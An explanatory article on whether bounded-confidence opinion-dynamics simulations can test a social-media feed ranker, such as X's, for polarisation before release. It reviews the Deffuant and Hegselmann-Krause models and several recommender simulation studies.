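# Testing a feed-ranking model for polarisation before release with bounded-confidence simulations

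## What is being tested, and what is a bounded-confidence simulation?

A feed-ranking model, or ranker, is the software that determines which posts each user of a social platform sees first. Platforms revise their rankers constantly, and critics have long suspected that some versions push users' political opinions apart. One way to check a new version for this effect before release is to run an agent-based simulation, in which many simulated people, or agents, follow simple rules. The ranker selects what each agent hears, and the researcher observes whether the agents' opinions draw together or split into camps.

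Some of the most studied rules for how opinions change assume bounded confidence, which means that people can be influenced only by opinions within a certain distance of their own. The two standard models date from around 2000, and neither was about social media. One came from research on European farmers and the other from theory about how panels of experts pool their estimates. It is an open question whether they are suitable for testing a feed-ranking model for polarisation. The answer matters in practice because European Union law already requires the largest platforms to assess certain risks before they deploy major new functions.

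### How a feed ranker works

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published more of its ranking code than its large rivals. According to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the documentation that accompanies the code, the For You feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the version of August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post, including the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. Scoring narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and the user is shown 35 of them.

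With the published weights, part of the sum looks like this, where P is a predicted probability:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + 20 × P(copy link) − 234 × P(report) + …

In an invented example, two posts differ only in how likely the user is to like or reply to them, and the ranker gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. The user has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, so A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. For post B both chances are 4 per cent, so B scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 and ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it. If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 0.5, A ranks higher, with 0.055 against 0.04. A "new ranker" can therefore differ from the old one by a single number. It can also differ in the adjustments made after the sum. For instance, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow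 by 0.75 and lowers the score of each further post by the same author.

These weights change over time. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that in the code Twitter released in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, so a reply was worth 54 likes. By August 2026, a reply was worth 10 likes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the weights multiply predicted probabilities and the model that predicts them has changed too, but it would be useful to know in advance how a shift of that size would affect polarisation.

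Reading the code will not show whether a feed-ranking model polarises people, because no term in the formula refers to anybody's opinion. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment on the January 2026 release, points out that earlier versions contained explicit political preferences, whereas any slant is now in a trained model that has learned which content draws likes, replies and retweets. That release also left out the weights; Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates their publication to 13 August. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the early-2026 code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Even with the weights, an outsider can learn how a ranker affects people only by running it on them or on a stand-in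 for them.

### What the usual tests can miss

Engineers routinely evaluate a ranker in two ways. In an accuracy test, they hold back part of the platform's log and check how well the new ranker predicts what users clicked. In a live comparison, or A/B test, they give the new ranker to a random sample of users for a few weeks and compare those users with everyone else.

Even a model that predicts clicks perfectly doesn't show how those clicks affect the user. The log also records reactions only to posts that the old ranker showed. In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues cite work by Chaney and colleagues on this loop, in which a system learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations shaped. The old ranker's choices therefore shape both the new model and any test on the same log.

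The live comparison has the large advantage of observing real behaviour under the new ranker, but it can miss slow effects and underestimate effects that spread between users. If a ranker moves the average user 0.002 a week towards one end of an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the shift is about 0.1 after a year but only 0.008 after a four-week trial, which survey noise would easily hide. If users in the trial also start to write angrier posts because angry posts now reach more people, their followers in the comparison group will read those posts too. Both groups then change, so the difference between them shrinks and the trial understates what a full launch would do.

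Lucherini and colleagues apply this argument to a well-known Facebook study by Bakshy and colleagues, which found that the news feed algorithm did little to narrow what users read compared with the users' own choices. They accept the study's measurements but object that it captures one moment in a system where users, content and algorithm evolve together over years, and that readers then treat it as an answer to the larger question. A simulation can cover any number of simulated years, but they concede that its result is "a statement about a model and not a real platform". Their argument shows a need for evidence about long-term effects, but leaves open whether simulations can provide it.

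### Three things called polarisation

Lucherini and colleagues also found that simulation papers define polarisation in slightly different ways, so results that look comparable often are not. The term is used for at least three phenomena.

Opinion polarisation is the division of a population's opinions into separated groups. A simple measure is the number of groups that each hold more than a small share of the population, say 5 per cent. Affective polarisation is dislike of people on the other political side. Survey researchers ask respondents to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100, then subtract the opposing party's score from the score for the respondent's own party. Audience polarisation is the gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning users click on or read. To measure it, one can give every news outlet a slant score from −1 (left) to 1 (right), average the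 scores over each camp's clicks, and take the difference between the two averages.

A ranker can change one of these kinds of polarisation without changing the others. It might show each camp more of its own press while nobody's opinion moves, or make the two camps loathe each other while their opinions and reading habits stay the same. Each agent in a bounded-confidence model has only an opinion, usually a single number. The model doesn't represent dislike or clicks, so it can forecast opinion polarisation at most. A model of clicks alone, with users and items but no opinions that change, can forecast audience polarisation but not what people come to think.

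Bounded-confidence models are an imperfect fit even for opinion polarisation. *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), places bounded confidence under fragmentation and discusses polarisation separately, with mechanisms such as distancing, in which people's opinions move away from one another. Standard bounded-confidence models do not include distancing.

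### The Deffuant model

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, published the simpler of the two models in 2000. Each agent i holds an opinion xᵢ between 0 and 1. At every step the computer picks two agents at random. If their opinions differ by less than the confidence bound ε, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the gap, the convergence rate:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ · [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

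xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ · [xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

When two people's opinions differ by less than a set bound, each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the difference; otherwise neither changes. The value of μ lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the two meet halfway. Deffuant and colleagues justified the bound by saying that people whose views are too far apart do not bother to discuss them, whether from lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. In a follow-up paper, *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues also interpreted the bound as a person's uncertainty, because someone unsure of a view will consider a wide range of alternatives. They were thinking of farmers deciding whether to adopt greener practices under the European Union's agricultural policy.

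If two people have opinions of 0.2 and 0.6, the gap between them is 0.4. With ε at 0.5 and μ at 0.5, they interact, each moves half the gap, and both end at 0.4. With ε at 0.3, the gap is too wide for them to interact, so their opinions never change, however often they meet. With ε at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, their first meeting moves them to 0.24 and 0.56, and they need many more meetings to agree.

Now add a third person at 0.8 and set ε to 0.45, with μ back at 0.5. If the people at 0.2 and 0.6 meet first, they settle on 0.4. The third person is then 0.4 away, within the bound, and repeated meetings bring all three together at about 0.53. If the people at 0.6 and 0.8 meet first, they settle on 0.7, which leaves the remaining person 0.5 away and permanently out of reach. Only the order of the meetings differs between the two cases, and it decides between consensus and permanent division. Weisbuch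 and colleagues noted in passing that random meetings make one outcome very likely in a large population, but that one can often construct a sequence of meetings that produces a different one. A ranker makes meetings non-random, which is the best reason to think that bounded-confidence models are relevant to feeds.

### The Hegselmann-Krause model

In the other standard model nobody meets in pairs. At each step every agent looks at the whole population, picks out everyone within ε (themselves included) and adopts the average of those opinions:

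xᵢ(t+1) = (1 / |Iᵢ(t)|) · Σ xⱼ(t), summed over all j in Iᵢ(t)

Here Iᵢ(t) is the set of agents whose opinions are at most ε from agent i's at time t, and |Iᵢ(t)| is their number. Ulrich Krause formulated the model in 1997, and Hegselmann and Krause first explored it thoroughly in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002).

Under this rule everyone updates at once, so chance plays no part, and the three people from the last example, at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 with ε still 0.45, always reach agreement. In the first round, the person at 0.2 averages with the person at 0.6 and moves to 0.4. The middle person averages with both of the others and moves to 0.53, and the person at 0.8 averages with the middle person and moves to 0.7. All three are now within 0.45 of one another, so the next round puts them all at 0.54.

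In earlier models of opinion change, people averaged the opinions around them with fixed weights, and everybody ended up agreeing as long as enough of them listened to one another. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the split communities that field studies kept finding. Hegselmann and Krause offered bounded confidence, in which people ignore distant opinions, as one answer. They also discussed a model by Friedkin and Johnsen in which people hold on to part of their initial opinion however much they hear. In their example, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75, still divided even though the model has no confidence bound. So a divided population is not by itself evidence that its members ignore distant opinions, because they may be holding on to their initial ones instead. The two explanations can lead to different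 advice about a ranker that shows people more of the other side.

### How the confidence bound sets the number of groups

When the Deffuant model starts with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, an agent at 0.5 has as many potential partners above as below, so the pulls roughly cancel. An agent near 0 has partners only above, so it drifts inward. These drifting agents pile up a little way in from the edge. The pile-up attracts more agents from both sides, a gap opens behind it, and the disturbance travels towards the middle of the scale. Deffuant and colleagues showed that, when ε is small, any local bump in the distribution grows and any valley empties, until a few narrow peaks remain in what they called a desert.

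Deffuant and colleagues estimated the number of peaks from their spacing. They reasoned that neighbouring peaks end up about 2ε apart and that the outermost ones lie about ε from the ends of the scale. Together, n peaks take up 2nε on a scale of length 1, so n is roughly 1/(2ε). The convergence rate hardly affects this count. It determines how long the process takes, as Castellano and colleagues (2007) confirm in their review, *Statistical physics of social dynamics*.

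The rule is a good rough guide, but it is inaccurate at the most important point, where one group becomes two. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, replaced the random agents with an equation for an infinitely large population and computed where the transitions fall. On a 0 to 1 scale, the central group splits in two when ε drops below about 0.267, whereas the rule puts the split at 0.25. Simulations with 1,000 agents in *The charm of independent voters* (2025) agree with the computed value. They produce one group above 0.27, typically two between 0.18 and 0.27, and three at 0.15.

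| ε on a 0 to 1 scale | The same ε on a −1 to 1 scale | 1/(2ε) | Large groups in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.79 | 1 |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 3 |

An analyst who estimates the bound at 0.28 when it is really 0.26 is off by 7 or 8 per cent, which would be considered very accurate in most social research. But as the rows for those two values show, the simulation would then forecast consensus for a population that, according to the model, will divide. An error twice as large, such as estimating 0.24 when the true value is 0.20, would not change the count. The accuracy required therefore depends on the true value, which nobody knows beforehand.

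Survey scales make this worse because many surveys record attitudes in whole points from 0 to 10, where the two bounds become 2.8 and 2.6 points. Under either bound, people two points apart influence each other and people three points apart do not, so answers in whole points cannot distinguish the bounds. It also matters on such a scale whether the gap must be smaller than ε or may equal it, a detail mathematicians can ignore, because gaps of exactly two points are common.

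Some papers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, so their confidence bounds are not directly comparable. *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) gives the general form of the rule, in which the number of groups is the whole-number part of w/(2ε) for a scale of width w and a bound ε. A bound of 0.4 therefore means one group on a scale from 0 to 1 and two on a scale from −1 to 1.

The choice of model can also reverse the result. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, each person averages the opinions of everyone within the confidence bound. According to Lorenz's survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), this model produces consensus down to a bound of about 0.19 on the 0 to 1 scale. At 0.22, it therefore still produces consensus, while a model in which people meet in random pairs produces a split. Anyone using such a model to study a platform has to say which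 process its users resemble, and a person scrolling through 35 posts in a row does not obviously fit either.

### What the simple rule leaves out

All these figures assume that everyone has the same bound and that opinions start out evenly spread. Real opinions are seldom evenly spread, and the model amplifies any initial unevenness, so the 1/(2ε) rule may not hold for a real population.

Unequal bounds have an even stronger effect. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 200 agents, of whom 192 had a bound of 0.2 and 8 had a bound of 0.4. For a long time the population stood in two camps near 0.35 and 0.75, as the lower bound would suggest. But the eight agents with the higher bound kept talking to both camps and slowly drew them together, and after about 12,000 meetings everyone agreed. An analyst who gave every agent the average bound, 0.208, would forecast permanent division, and one who used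 the right mixture but stopped the simulation early would also report division. A pre-release test therefore needs a stated time horizon and a way to convert simulated meetings into weeks. Even if μ doesn't affect the final number of groups, it strongly affects where opinions stand a year after launch.

The outcome also depends on which agents can meet. When Weisbuch and colleagues placed their agents on a square grid and let them talk only to their four neighbours, a bound of 0.3 still produced a large majority with opinions near 0.5, but a few isolated agents stayed close to 0 or 1. They reported no such isolated agents at that bound when any agent could meet any other.

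Anyone counting clusters in a simulation has to decide whether to include the small ones. Ben-Naim and colleagues found clusters between the large ones that were about ten thousand times smaller. Deffuant and colleagues saw "wings" of a few per cent of agents at the ends of the scale and excluded them from their count. That is reasonable in a theoretical paper, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, a few per cent at the extremes may be what a regulator is worried about.

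The choice of measure goes deeper than this. Many researchers use the variance of opinions, the average squared distance from the mean, as an index of polarisation. Opinions spread evenly over 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.083. Two equal camps at 0.25 and 0.75 have a variance of 0.0625. By the count of groups the population has gone from no camps to two; by the variance it has become less polarised. This is no accident of the numbers. Every successful meeting in the Deffuant model leaves the pair's average where it was and narrows the gap between them, so the variance of the whole population can only fall, whoever meets whom. A strict Deffuant simulation can find that one ranker leaves more variance behind than another, but it cannot forecast that variance will rise above today's level under any ranker at all. (The proof needs both parties to move. When a reader shifts towards a distant author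 who never hears of it, variance can go up.)

There are, finally, relatives of these models in which influence fades gradually instead of stopping at a line. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, use one such version: the probability that two agents influence each other is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ · (ε − gap)))

so that it is close to 1 when the gap is far below ε, one half when the gap equals ε, and close to 0 when the gap is far above it. The larger ρ is, the steeper the drop around ε. As ρ grows without limit the strict model returns. Modellers like the gradual form because it lets them apply standard statistics, and because a single conversation across the line does not refute it. But it behaves differently. Take the pair at 0.2 and 0.6 again, with ε at 0.3 and ρ at 20. The strict rule keeps them apart for ever. Under the gradual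 rule each meeting has a 12 per cent chance of success, and in ten meetings the chance of at least one success is 72 per cent. Since no gap is ever quite unbridgeable, separate camps in such a model merge if one waits long enough, though the wait may be absurdly long. The final number of groups, the strict model's central result, stops being a meaningful forecast, and evidence that the gradual version fits some data does not carry over to the strict one.

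### From a toy population to a forecast

For most of these models' history, researchers used them to explore what could happen under given assumptions. Borile and colleagues describe a shift towards using them to forecast, which places additional demands on a model.

Calibration means estimating a model's parameters from data. In a bounded-confidence simulation, these are at least ε and μ, and usually people's initial opinions. Traditionally, researchers run the simulation with many settings and keep those whose output looks most like the real population. Borile and colleagues criticise this method as subjective. They propose writing down the probability of the observed interactions under each setting and choosing the setting that makes them most probable.

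A good fit after calibration proves little, because the analyst chose the parameters to produce it. Validation means checking the model's predictions against data not used in calibration. For example, an analyst might fit the model to opinions and interactions from January to June, then use it to forecast opinions in December.

The forecast then needs to be compared with a baseline, and the natural one is a no-change forecast, which predicts that everyone will hold the same opinions in December as in June. This baseline is hard to beat because most people's political opinions move little in half a year. If the average person moves by 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale, the baseline is off by 0.03 on average, and a simulation that moves people steadily towards two camps has to move nearly all of them in the right direction to do better. A calibrated model can also match the baseline if calibration sets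 its convergence rate so low that opinions barely change. Such a model would appear accurate but be useless for comparing rankers.

The claim under test is that a bounded-confidence simulation, fitted to real data, can tell a more polarising ranker from a less polarising one before release. The simulation only has to put the two rankers in the right order, which is less demanding than forecasting everyone's opinions. However, at least one of the rankers is new, so there are no data on how people behave under it. Errors shared by both runs also may not cancel when the rankers are compared. Suppose the true confidence bound is 0.26, close enough to the transition for the choice of ranker to decide whether a population splits, but the analyst has estimated it at 0.35. Both simulated populations may then reach consensus, making the two rankers appear equally harmless.

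## How is a ranking model put into the simulation, and what do such simulations find?

In the standard bounded-confidence models, agents either meet at random (Deffuant) or hear everyone within their confidence bound (Hegselmann-Krause). To test a ranker, a researcher instead lets it control who hears whom, then runs many rounds in which its selections and the agents' opinions affect each other. Researchers have built this loop in very different ways, and several of their findings contradict one another. Many of the contradictions come from the researchers' assumptions about people and have little to do with the ranker.

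### The loop between ranker and user

A full round has five steps:

1. The ranker selects posts for each agent.
2. The agent engages with a post or ignores it. Usually the chance of a click or a like is higher when the post is close to the agent's own opinion.
3. The agent's opinion moves or stays put. In a strict bounded-confidence model it can move only if the post lies within ε.
4. The ranker adds the agent's reaction to its records, which changes what it selects next.
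5. The agent may follow a new account or drop an old one, which changes the posts available in the next round.

Few studies include all five steps, and small decisions within a step can matter a great deal. For example, if a post that an agent scrolls past still moves its opinion, then exposure alone changes opinions, and clicks only affect what the ranker selects next. The ranker's inputs also matter. X's ranker uses behaviour such as likes and replies, whereas several simulated rankers use the agents' opinions directly, which a real platform can only guess at.

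### A ranker reduced to one number

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (2019), replaced the ranker with a formula and left out clicks, learning and changing links. They took the Deffuant model and altered only how agents meet. Once the computer has picked agent i, it picks a partner j with probability

pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σ dᵢₖ^(−γ), summed over every agent k other than i

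where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two opinions on a 0 to 1 scale. The chance of meeting someone at distance d is therefore proportional to d to the power −γ. At γ = 0 everyone is equally likely and the original model returns. The larger γ is, the more the formula favours like-minded partners. After the meeting the usual Deffuant rule applies, with μ at 0.5.

Suppose an agent has three possible partners, at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. At γ = 1 their weights are 1/0.1 = 10, 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.4 = 2.5. These add up to 17.5, so the nearest partner gets 10/17.5, or 57 per cent, of the meetings. At γ = 2 the weights are 100, 25 and 6.25.

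| Distance to partner | Share of meetings at γ = 0 | At γ = 1 | At γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 57% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 29% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 14% | 5% |

If ε is 0.45, all three partners can influence the agent, but the near one moves it by only 0.05 and the far one by 0.2, so the average move per meeting falls from 0.12 at γ = 0 to 0.07 at γ = 2. The effect is much stronger once groups have formed. To avoid dividing by zero, Sîrbu and colleagues treated any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. A partner that close gets a thousand times the weight of a partner at 0.1 when γ = 1, and a million times when γ = 2. Agents inside a tight group then spend nearly all their meetings with people who agree with them.

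Sîrbu and colleagues ran this 100 times for each setting, with 500 agents and evenly spread opinions. They measured the effective number of groups, which is 2 for two equal groups and slightly above 1 for one large group with a few outliers. At ε = 0.35, the original model produced one group, and more began to appear when γ reached about 1.3. At ε = 0.32, they appeared before γ reached 1, and the average was close to two by γ = 1.6. At ε = 0.2, the population split in two even without a ranker, and raising γ moved the number towards three. When ε was above 0.4, one group formed at every γ they tried.

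The time to settle grew much faster than the number of groups. At ε = 0.4, the population reached consensus at both γ = 0 and γ = 1.6, but according to the guide curve they plotted, it needed more than a hundred times as many meetings at γ = 1.6. They argue that a consensus this slow would never arrive in practice. The slowdown also appeared at ε = 1, where no opinion is too distant to have influence, so unlike the permanent splits, it does not depend on bounded confidence.

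Sîrbu and colleagues measured polarisation by counting groups and by the average distance between pairs of opinions. They prove that this distance can only fall during a run, as the variance does, so "amplifies" in the paper's title refers to an increase relative to the same population with γ at 0. This is a legitimate comparison between two rankers, but it cannot support a claim that feeds have made a society more divided than it used to be.

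Near the transition between one group and two, identical settings gave consensus in some runs and a split in others, so a single run there is almost useless. Smaller populations split more easily. The result also held on a network where each newcomer formed five links, but when each formed only one, more groups emerged.

### Recommenders that learn from clicks

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled the part that the γ formula leaves out. They had one user, no peers and no confidence bound, but their recommender learned from clicks. Opinions run from −1 to 1. In each round the recommender shows one article, either for (+1) or against (−1) some proposal, and the user clicks with probability

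½ + ½ × opinion × position

A user whose opinion is 0.3 therefore clicks on 65 per cent of the articles in favour and 35 per cent of those against. The recommender tracks the click rate for each side. It shows articles from the side with the higher rate 95 per cent of the time and from the other side 5 per cent of the time, to keep learning. After each headline, whether or not the user clicks on it, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the article's position, with weights of 15, 70 and 15 per cent in one example.

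Their formula gives the long-run opinion of the user who starts at 0.3. If articles in favour keep the lead, the average position shown is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the opinion tends towards (0.15 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.9) / 0.3 = 0.6. If a few chance clicks give articles against the lead and they keep it, the opinion tends towards −0.3. If the recommender chooses by coin toss, it tends towards 0.15. The click rates in the three cases are about 77, 64 and 50 per cent. The recommender therefore gets more clicks by making this user more extreme, although nobody programmed it to change opinions, and chance clicks early on can decide the direction.

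Rossi and colleagues show that more randomness in the recommendations reduces the effect but also lowers the click rate. For a user whose opinion starts at 0, showing the less-clicked side 25 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent cuts the shift in opinion from 0.45 to 0.25. It also cuts the gain in click rate over a coin toss from 20 percentage points to 6. *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks* simulates users who update their beliefs by rational Bayesian reasoning. In its simulations, personalised recommendation raised polarisation by a small but statistically significant amount, and giving users a taste for novelty did not significantly reduce it.

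A thousand copies of Rossi's neutral user would divide into two camps, near 0.45 and −0.45, even though none of them hears from other users or ignores distant views. A recommender that learns from clicks can therefore keep a population divided without a confidence bound, as attachment to initial opinions can.

The result depends heavily on there being only two kinds of article, both extreme. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, modelled users similarly but allowed articles at any position. Their recommender repeats whichever item has pleased the user most and tries a new one at fixed intervals. They solved one case exactly, in which each user gets one random item at the start and keeps it, and the items have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' initial opinions. If users have no lasting attachment to those opinions,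 each ends up at the position of their item. The typical user moves by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large change of mind, but the distribution of opinions ends up the same as at the start because the users have in effect swapped positions.

Anonymous surveys taken before and after would show no change in the population's opinions, even though individuals had changed theirs. This discrepancy fades as people become more attached to their initial opinions. A simulation that reports only the number of opinion groups would make such a ranker look harmless, which is correct for polarisation but badly understates the ranker's influence on individuals.

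Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, connected the two results by varying how many positions the content could take. They simulated 500 users of a video feed for 1,000 rounds, again with opinions on a −1 to 1 scale and without a confidence bound. Each user likes, dislikes or ignores a video and watches some fraction of it. The longer they watch, the further their opinion moves. The recommender scores each video on the user's past likes and watch time, and on the video's current popularity among all users.

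When content took only two positions, one at each extreme, the population polarised sharply, as in Rossi's model. With three to nine positions, one item tended to go viral and opinions gathered around it. With eleven or more, most users received content near their initial opinions and the distribution of opinions barely changed, as Lanzetti and colleagues had found. Giving popularity more than half the weight in the score also brought opinions together, because the item that went viral was usually neutral or nearly so.

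That last finding is reassuring only if viral political content really is bland. The model's watch-time rule is also questionable in two ways. Watch time depends on the user's opinion multiplied by the video's position, so with Davidson and Ye's settings a user at 0.2 watches 55 per cent of a video that matches their view exactly and 73 per cent of one at the extreme of 1. Likes favour the matching video, but the watch-time rule makes every user who leans even slightly to one side watch more of the extreme videos on that side. Users also always watch 50 per cent of a neutral video, whatever their opinion, a limitation that Davidson and Ye acknowledge. A different watch-time curve might change how far the population polarises without any change to the recommender's code.

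### Recommenders that change who follows whom

Platforms also suggest accounts to follow, and over time this changes the pool from which a feed ranker selects posts. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, simulated these suggestions on networks of 400 users and about 5,500 links. When a user accepts a suggestion, the new link replaces an old one chosen at random, because attention is limited. Opinions then change through the links. They used two theories of influence to check that their findings did not depend on just one. The first was a strict bounded-confidence rule, with ε and μ both at 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale, under which only the follower moves. In the second, agents resemble doctors who share drug-trial results and update their belief that a new drug works better than the old one.

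They ran each recommender 500 times on every type of starting network and compared the results with runs that had no recommender. They measured echo chambers by the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they follow. The recommenders consistently raised this correlation when people in the same community already tended to agree and many links still ran between communities. If neighbours did not agree to begin with, the effect was very small and sometimes negative. If the network had already separated into like-minded communities, a recommender could raise the correlation little further. This pattern appeared under both theories of influence.

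Changing the rule for unfollowing had a much larger effect in Cinus and colleagues' simulations. Their recommender here was Personalised PageRank, a standard algorithm that suggests accounts a random walk along the links from the user would often reach. In a bounded-confidence population with agreeing neighbours and open communities, it raised the correlation by 0.08 when users dropped accounts at random and by 0.76 when they tended to drop accounts they disagreed with. On a network where neighbours did not agree at first, the same switch moved the change in correlation from −0.03 to +0.64. The comparison runs contained no unfollowing, so the method attributes the whole difference to the recommender, even though most of it comes from the users' decisions about whom to drop. A regulator could therefore fail a ranker because of the modeller's guess about how users unfollow.

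These figures describe who is connected to whom rather than how polarised opinions are, and the two need not change together. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) tracks both over time. Its model has 500 agents, who each follow about 15 others and also see ten recommended posts. Agents average the posts within their confidence bound, as in the Hegselmann-Krause model, and move part of the way towards that average. They may also repost what they read, and they may unfollow an account they disagree with and instead follow one whose recommended post they agree with.

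One recommender selects the posts closest to the agent's opinion, and another selects posts from accounts that share many contacts with the agent. When opinions and links changed at comparable speeds, the opinion-matching recommender tended to separate the network first and divide opinions later, so a simulation that stopped early would find a separated network with largely undivided opinions. In populations that eventually reached consensus, though, the same recommender tended to avoid a temporary phase of strong polarisation, so an early measurement could also make it look better than the other recommender. Populations whose networks separated first nearly always reached consensus if agents could not repost, but a substantial proportion stayed divided if reposting was allowed.

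Zhao and colleagues varied the speeds and the rate of reposting widely but used only one confidence bound, 0.45 on a −1 to 1 scale. This equals 0.225 on a 0 to 1 scale, not far above the bound of about 0.19 below which the standard Hegselmann-Krause model stops producing consensus. The order of events they found may hold at other bounds, but they did not test this.

### Why the findings conflict

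Some of the disagreement arises only because the studies use different points of comparison. Sîrbu and colleagues also started some populations with a gap in the middle of the opinion scale, and these ended up more divided than populations without one. Davidson and Ye found that a population already in two camps mostly did not get worse. These findings are compatible, because the first describes how divided the population is at the end and the second how much it has changed since the start. Cinus and colleagues used a third measure, the difference from a run without a recommender. Choosing between two rankers requires comparing a run of each from the same starting population, and a ranker can do well in that comparison even if the population remains deeply divided.

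Other disagreements between simulations are real, and come from different assumptions about how people respond to one another. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, argue that nobody can say whether personalisation, the tailoring of feeds to each user, increases polarisation without knowing how people respond. Bounded-confidence models assume that people ignore distant opinions. In a rejection model, someone who reads a post expressing a distant opinion moves further away from it. In a reinforcement model, people exchange arguments, and a conversation between two people on the same side makes both more extreme, even the one who already held the stronger view.

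The table applies these assumptions to an invented reader whose opinion is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also applies plain averaging, as in the models of Rossi and Lanzetti. Attraction and repulsion move the reader by a tenth of the gap, reinforcement moves the reader by 0.05, and the confidence bound is 0.3.

| Assumption about influence | Opinion after a post at 0.6 | Opinion after a post at 0.1 | If the ranker swaps the distant post for the close one |
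|---|---|---|---|
| Distant opinions ignored (bounded confidence) | 0.69 | 0.70 | No influence from the other side is lost |
| All opinions attract (averaging) | 0.69 | 0.64 | A strong moderating pull disappears |
| Distant opinions repel (rejection) | 0.69 | 0.76 | A push towards the extreme disappears |
| Same side reinforces (reinforcement) | 0.75 | 0.65 | A push towards the extreme replaces a moderating pull |

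Under rejection, more personalisation reduces polarisation. Opponents seldom meet, so they stop pushing each other apart, and the most extreme agents hear mainly from slightly milder agents, who gradually moderate their opinions. Keijzer and Mäs show simulation runs in which personalisation increases polarisation under reinforcement and decreases it under rejection. They consider the evidence inconclusive about which assumption is right for online communication, and think a mixture is likely. Sîrbu and colleagues also acknowledge, about their own model, that a ranker favouring like-minded contact could help consensus if disagreement repels.

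A bounded-confidence test can't detect a ranker that polarises people by showing them opponents who infuriate them, because those posts have no effect in the model. It could even score that ranker above a better one if the ranker also showed people enough middle-ground posts to keep opinions together.

The structure of the network can also change the result. Keijzer and Mäs ran a bounded-confidence model on 120 agents with ten contacts each and varied how often an agent's contacts were also connected to one another. More tightly knit networks produced more opinion groups at every confidence bound tested, and the effect was strongest at the smallest bound, 0.1. When more of an agent's links go to people already in its group, fewer go to outsiders who might have joined it. In a separate experiment with a model of cultural traits, messages broadcast to all of an agent's contacts at once left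 more disagreement than messages sent to one contact at a time, especially when personalisation was strong. Posts on a platform are broadcasts, which is a reason to distrust results from simulations where agents meet in pairs.

In their bounded-confidence runs, they represented stronger personalisation by a smaller ε, reasoning that a ranker which hides distant views has the same effect as a reader who ignores them. That is reasonable for a theoretical demonstration, but in a test of a ranker it would combine the ranker's effect and the users' own tolerance for distant views in one parameter. If ε = 0.2 best fits a platform's data, the users may be narrow-minded, or they may be open-minded people with a narrow feed. A new ranker would help only in the second case.

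### The real ranker or a stand-in

Keijzer and Mäs propose computational "crash-tests" of communication technology before its release. A car crash test uses a real car and a dummy passenger, but nearly all the studies above use simplified stand-ins for both the recommender and its users. The exception is Cinus and colleagues, who treat the recommender as a black box and ran three working algorithms in their simulation. One of them, SALSA, follows a method that Twitter engineers described for the "Who to Follow" service. However, all three were reimplementations, with scores rescaled to make them comparable, and they suggest accounts to follow rather than rank posts.

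Cinus and colleagues also ran an idealised recommender that matches people by opinion, using the formula of Sîrbu and colleagues. It always strengthened echo chambers overall. Personalised PageRank and SALSA weakened them in some networks already divided into communities, because these algorithms can suggest accounts far from the user. Testing the formula in place of the algorithms would therefore have given the wrong direction for the effect on echo chambers in those networks. On a different measure, how well separated the two sides of the whole network are, both algorithms mostly increased the division.

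A stand-in runs in moments, so a researcher can repeat it thousands of times, and with only one parameter it is easy to see what causes a result. But it loses the connection to the product. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 0.5, the scoring formula alone wouldn't show whether γ would rise, fall or stay the same, because that depends on whether users reply more to people they agree with or to people they can't stand. Two rankers that engineers regard as very different might also share the same γ, and the simulation would then be identical for both.

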